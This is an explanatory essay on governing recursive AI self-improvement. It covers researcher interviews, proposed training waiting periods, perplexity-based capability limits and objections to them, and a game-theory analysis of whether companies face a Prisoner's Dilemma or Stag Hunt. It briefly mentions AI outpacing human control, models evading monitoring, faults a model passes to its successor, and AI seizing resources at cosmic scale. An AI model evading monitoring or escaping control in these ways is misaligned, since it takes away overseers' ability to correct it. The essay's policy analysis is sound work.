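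In 18 interviews, the researchers described automated research as amplifying other risks from AI. One said, "It just speeds up other threat models." In 17, they feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Only six raised the concentration of power. Most therefore seem to have had the argument from speed in mind.

Many also expected the loop to be hard to see. Of the 20 who clearly said whether companies would release models capable of AI research, half expected companies to keep them internal and a fifth expected a public release. One reason for keeping them internal was that computing power is scarce. A researcher estimated that $100,000 of computing power might do AI research that would cost $1 million in salaries, so a company could gain more by using the model than by selling access to it.

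The researchers were divided on whether governments should set red lines for autonomous AI research, and even supporters saw problems:

- A precise rule may miss the real danger. One participant said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the explosion people fear. For example, a government could easily check whether a model scores above 90% on a set of research tasks, but the loop might speed up at 70% or stay weak at 95%.
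- Checking compliance could be a "nightmare", and some thought enforcement would require unjustifiable surveillance. A compiler that optimises code is already a mild form of self-improvement, so companies could argue about what counts.
- A line that comes too early could prevent useful work, and one that comes too late would be no help.

One researcher at a leading company predicted that AI might pass any threshold people chose in 2025 without it being "that big of a deal". Consistent with this, Anthropic has since plausibly crossed its own threshold without a catastrophe, though it meant that threshold only as an early warning.

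Almost all the researchers favoured more transparency, and five clearly preferred it to fixed thresholds, often without being asked. But the interviews took place just before the period in which METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Reporting works best if a government has time to read the reports and decide what to do, and faster progress gives it less time to do so.

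### A wait that targets the loop

Amodei's proposed speed limit is meant to restrict recursive self-improvement without having to measure it first. The proposal, as quoted by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, would bar companies from using a significantly more capable model to improve future models until a waiting period had passed. The period would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend it.

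Anthropic is voluntarily trying a shorter version. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to improve the capabilities of future models, according to a passage from Amodei in Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Amodei calls this an experiment and "a first small step".

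The rule works by lengthening the generation time. Suppose a company finishes a new model every 120 days and immediately uses it to develop the next. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 12%, and a 75-day wait by at most 63%. The real effect would be smaller because researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait. If the cycle shrank to 14 days, the 14-day wait could double it. A waiting period therefore has more effect as the loop gets faster, which is when people most need it.

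It also sets a minimum generation time. By Ord's argument, this would rule out an asymptote in any loop that requires new frontier models. Progress could still be extremely fast if each model were much better than the last, and a company could keep improving the software tools around a model it was already allowed to use.

Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimated how much various measures would delay two milestones. Its figures are medians of wide distributions:

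| Measure | Delay to AI that can fully automate AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The estimate for the longer wait is generous because it assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The estimates for the 14-day wait assume the wait stays in force throughout the acceleration. By comparison, the project estimated that Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue.

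The mathematician Olle Häggström considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Even if the loop needed six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level of capability, which he considers optimistic, the waits would add up to only 84 days. This is a fair criticism of the length, but it doesn't undermine the method, since a regulator could make the wait much longer. Lifland supports waiting periods but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and therefore an agreement with China.

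A waiting period is also easier to check than an acceleration, because auditors could look at the date when training finished and at records of what the model did afterwards. They would still have to decide whether the model was "significantly" more capable than the last, and whether a given project was capabilities research. Using the model to help build a better way of finding errors in training data, for instance, might improve both safety and capabilities.

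### A limit that targets capability

OpenAI's leaders have proposed restricting AI's abilities rather than self-improvement itself. In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing such limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where a lower score is better. Companies would commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone.

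The measure has advantages. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that loss has remained a good guide to progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Pachocki also published OpenAI's figures, although he acknowledged they would give competitors a clearer picture of its position. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks perplexity is a much better basis for pacing than computing power alone, because much of the acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

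Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal and published the company's own figures in return. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives three objections to using loss as a limit.

The first is that pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns in its second stage of training, reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined capability index, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设"限速牌"，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

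Companies could also cheat easily by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse without making it less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, suggest the extreme case of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly, since it would be wrong about every Z, but could still do excellent research.

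Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intended. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan works for a competitor, but Pachocki had already acknowledged in his post that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining and is hard to compare between companies. The figures for the four OpenAI models also support the first objection.

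Vladimir Ivanov studied reasoning models that anyone can download in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose about half as fast as among the best such models overall (52%, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading companies' models, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. The effect might be smaller, since companies would move staff and computing power to the methods they could still improve.

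Larsen and colleagues think the limit would be worthwhile as one of several measures. Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Tracking that speedup is a way to measure the self-improvement loop, so the two approaches are closer than they first seem.

A capability limit works regardless of what caused the progress. If a company were developing a dangerous model by hiring thousands of people and buying more computers, a waiting period on AI-led research would barely slow it down, but a capability limit could stop it. The argument from speed favours capability limits because it depends on how soon a dangerous capability arrives.

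A waiting period is better suited than a capability limit to dealing with faults that a model passes on to its successor. It gives people time to examine a model before it can influence its successor, even if the model is only slightly more capable than the last. A capability limit would allow any model below the limit to start on its successor immediately.

### When starting is a Prisoner's Dilemma

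Companies often say that they can't hold back alone. When Anthropic loosened its safety policy, Kaplan said that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training models while competitors pressed ahead (Fortune, 2026). The usual name for this problem is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both held back.

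Conitzer tested whether that description is right, using a two-player game in which each player decides whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player gains 1 from starting and nothing from the other player's process. Each process also does expected damage *r* to both players. Conitzer first assumed that the damage adds up, so two processes do 2*r*. The last row of the table shows the case where a second process adds no risk.

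| *r* | Does the damage add up? | Both start | Only you start | Only the other starts | Neither starts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Yes | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 | Both start, and both gain |
| 3/4 | Yes | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 3/2 | Yes | −2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 | Neither starts |
| 3/2 | No | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 | Each does best to copy the other |

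If the damage adds up, starting always changes a player's own payoff by 1 − *r*, whatever the other player does. A selfish player should therefore start if *r* is below 1. But if both players start, each gets 1 − 2*r*, which is negative once *r* is above 1/2, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma only when *r* is between 1/2 and 1. When *r* is above 1, even a completely selfish player does better by not starting.

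If a second player starting adds no further damage, the game is never a Prisoner's Dilemma. Below 1, both players gain by starting. Above 1, each should hold back if the other does, but start if the other starts, because the damage will then happen anyway. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt. It would apply if, for example, self-improving AI were either always disastrous or always safe, and nobody knew which.

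Conitzer thinks the truth is probably somewhere in between. If, for example, two processes do one and a half times as much damage as one, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when *r* is between 2/3 and 1, and a Stag Hunt when *r* is between 1 and 2. Above 2, neither player should start.

Conitzer compares the Stag Hunt to two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light a candle if living there alone, but if one is already burning candles, the other might as well enjoy some too. He thinks they would most likely end up in this foolish position gradually. They have always lit small candles safely, and they keep lighting candles out of habit when the shops start selling only large ones. AI companies may similarly be used to everyone pressing ahead.

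An agreement needs penalties in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each side gains by breaking its promise. In a Stag Hunt, each side wants to keep its promise as long as it believes the other will, so reliable evidence that the other side is complying may be enough. Kaplan's remark about stopping alone fits the Stag Hunt better, as does Anthropic's statement that it would expect to slow down if others verifiably did the same.

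The game leaves out the fear of falling behind, which could make cooperation harder. If a player who holds back while the other starts loses an extra 1, then even in the third row each player should start if the other does, although both would end up at −2. Disagreement about the risk, which the game also leaves out, could have the same effect. A company that puts *r* at 1/4 will start whatever its rival does, and the rival may follow even if it puts *r* at 3/2. Sharing evidence about incidents, as Chan and colleagues recommend, might then do more good than threatening penalties.

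An agreement also needs a clear point at which someone counts as having "started". No such point exists yet, but Conitzer points out that people could create one by defining a red line. Even an imperfect definition of recursive self-improvement could help, because it would give rivals something specific they could all promise not to do.

In June 2026, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modelled on treaties that limited intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that the leading companies would have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed down. Checking this would be harder than counting missiles, because the same data centre can run a company's chatbot one day and automated AI research the next. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted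 that Anthropic was genuinely calling for a slowdown.

### Conditions for going ahead

A pause also needs a rule for ending it. In October 2026, Conitzer attended an event organised by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, where his working group had to specify when it would make sense to proceed with recursive self-improvement. The group's leader wanted a list of concrete, achievable conditions. One member couldn't imagine any reasonable list and declined to take part.

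After two sessions, the others had filled a spreadsheet with widely differing conditions. Some were fairly practical, such as fixing weaknesses in cybersecurity first. Others required a deep understanding of how to align more advanced AI with what is good for humanity. One was a guarantee that the AI wouldn't launch space probes and seize most of the universe, and Conitzer doesn't think it was a joke.

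Part of the trouble was the definition. The group had to decide whether a process counts if people still do some of the steps, supply the hardware or approve each change. But Conitzer thinks the deeper problem was that people imagined different outcomes if the process took off:

- AI much like today's but far better at tasks such as hacking and proving theorems, still working mainly through computers.
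- AI that also acts independently in the physical world, for example by running robot factories, but reasons in ways people can understand.
- AI that thinks in ways people can't follow. Asking people for feedback would be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey.

Better cybersecurity might be a sensible condition for the first outcome, but it would do little about the third. Conitzer doesn't know who, if anyone, has worked out which outcome is most likely, and he wants much more clarity before anyone proceeds. He is also sceptical of leaving the problem to AI systems that do safety research. If people hand over that research completely, their last piece of safety work would be building the AI that takes it over, and they would have to get it right without understanding what they were preparing for.

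Given this disagreement, the default matters a lot. If a group couldn't agree on conditions, a moratorium of the kind Ord prefers would continue, while a pause with a fixed end date would expire and let companies resume. A 60- to 90-day wait resembles a pause with an end date, since a company could use its new model once the time was up unless the agency had found a reason to extend the wait. Amodei rejects stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable, while Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China.
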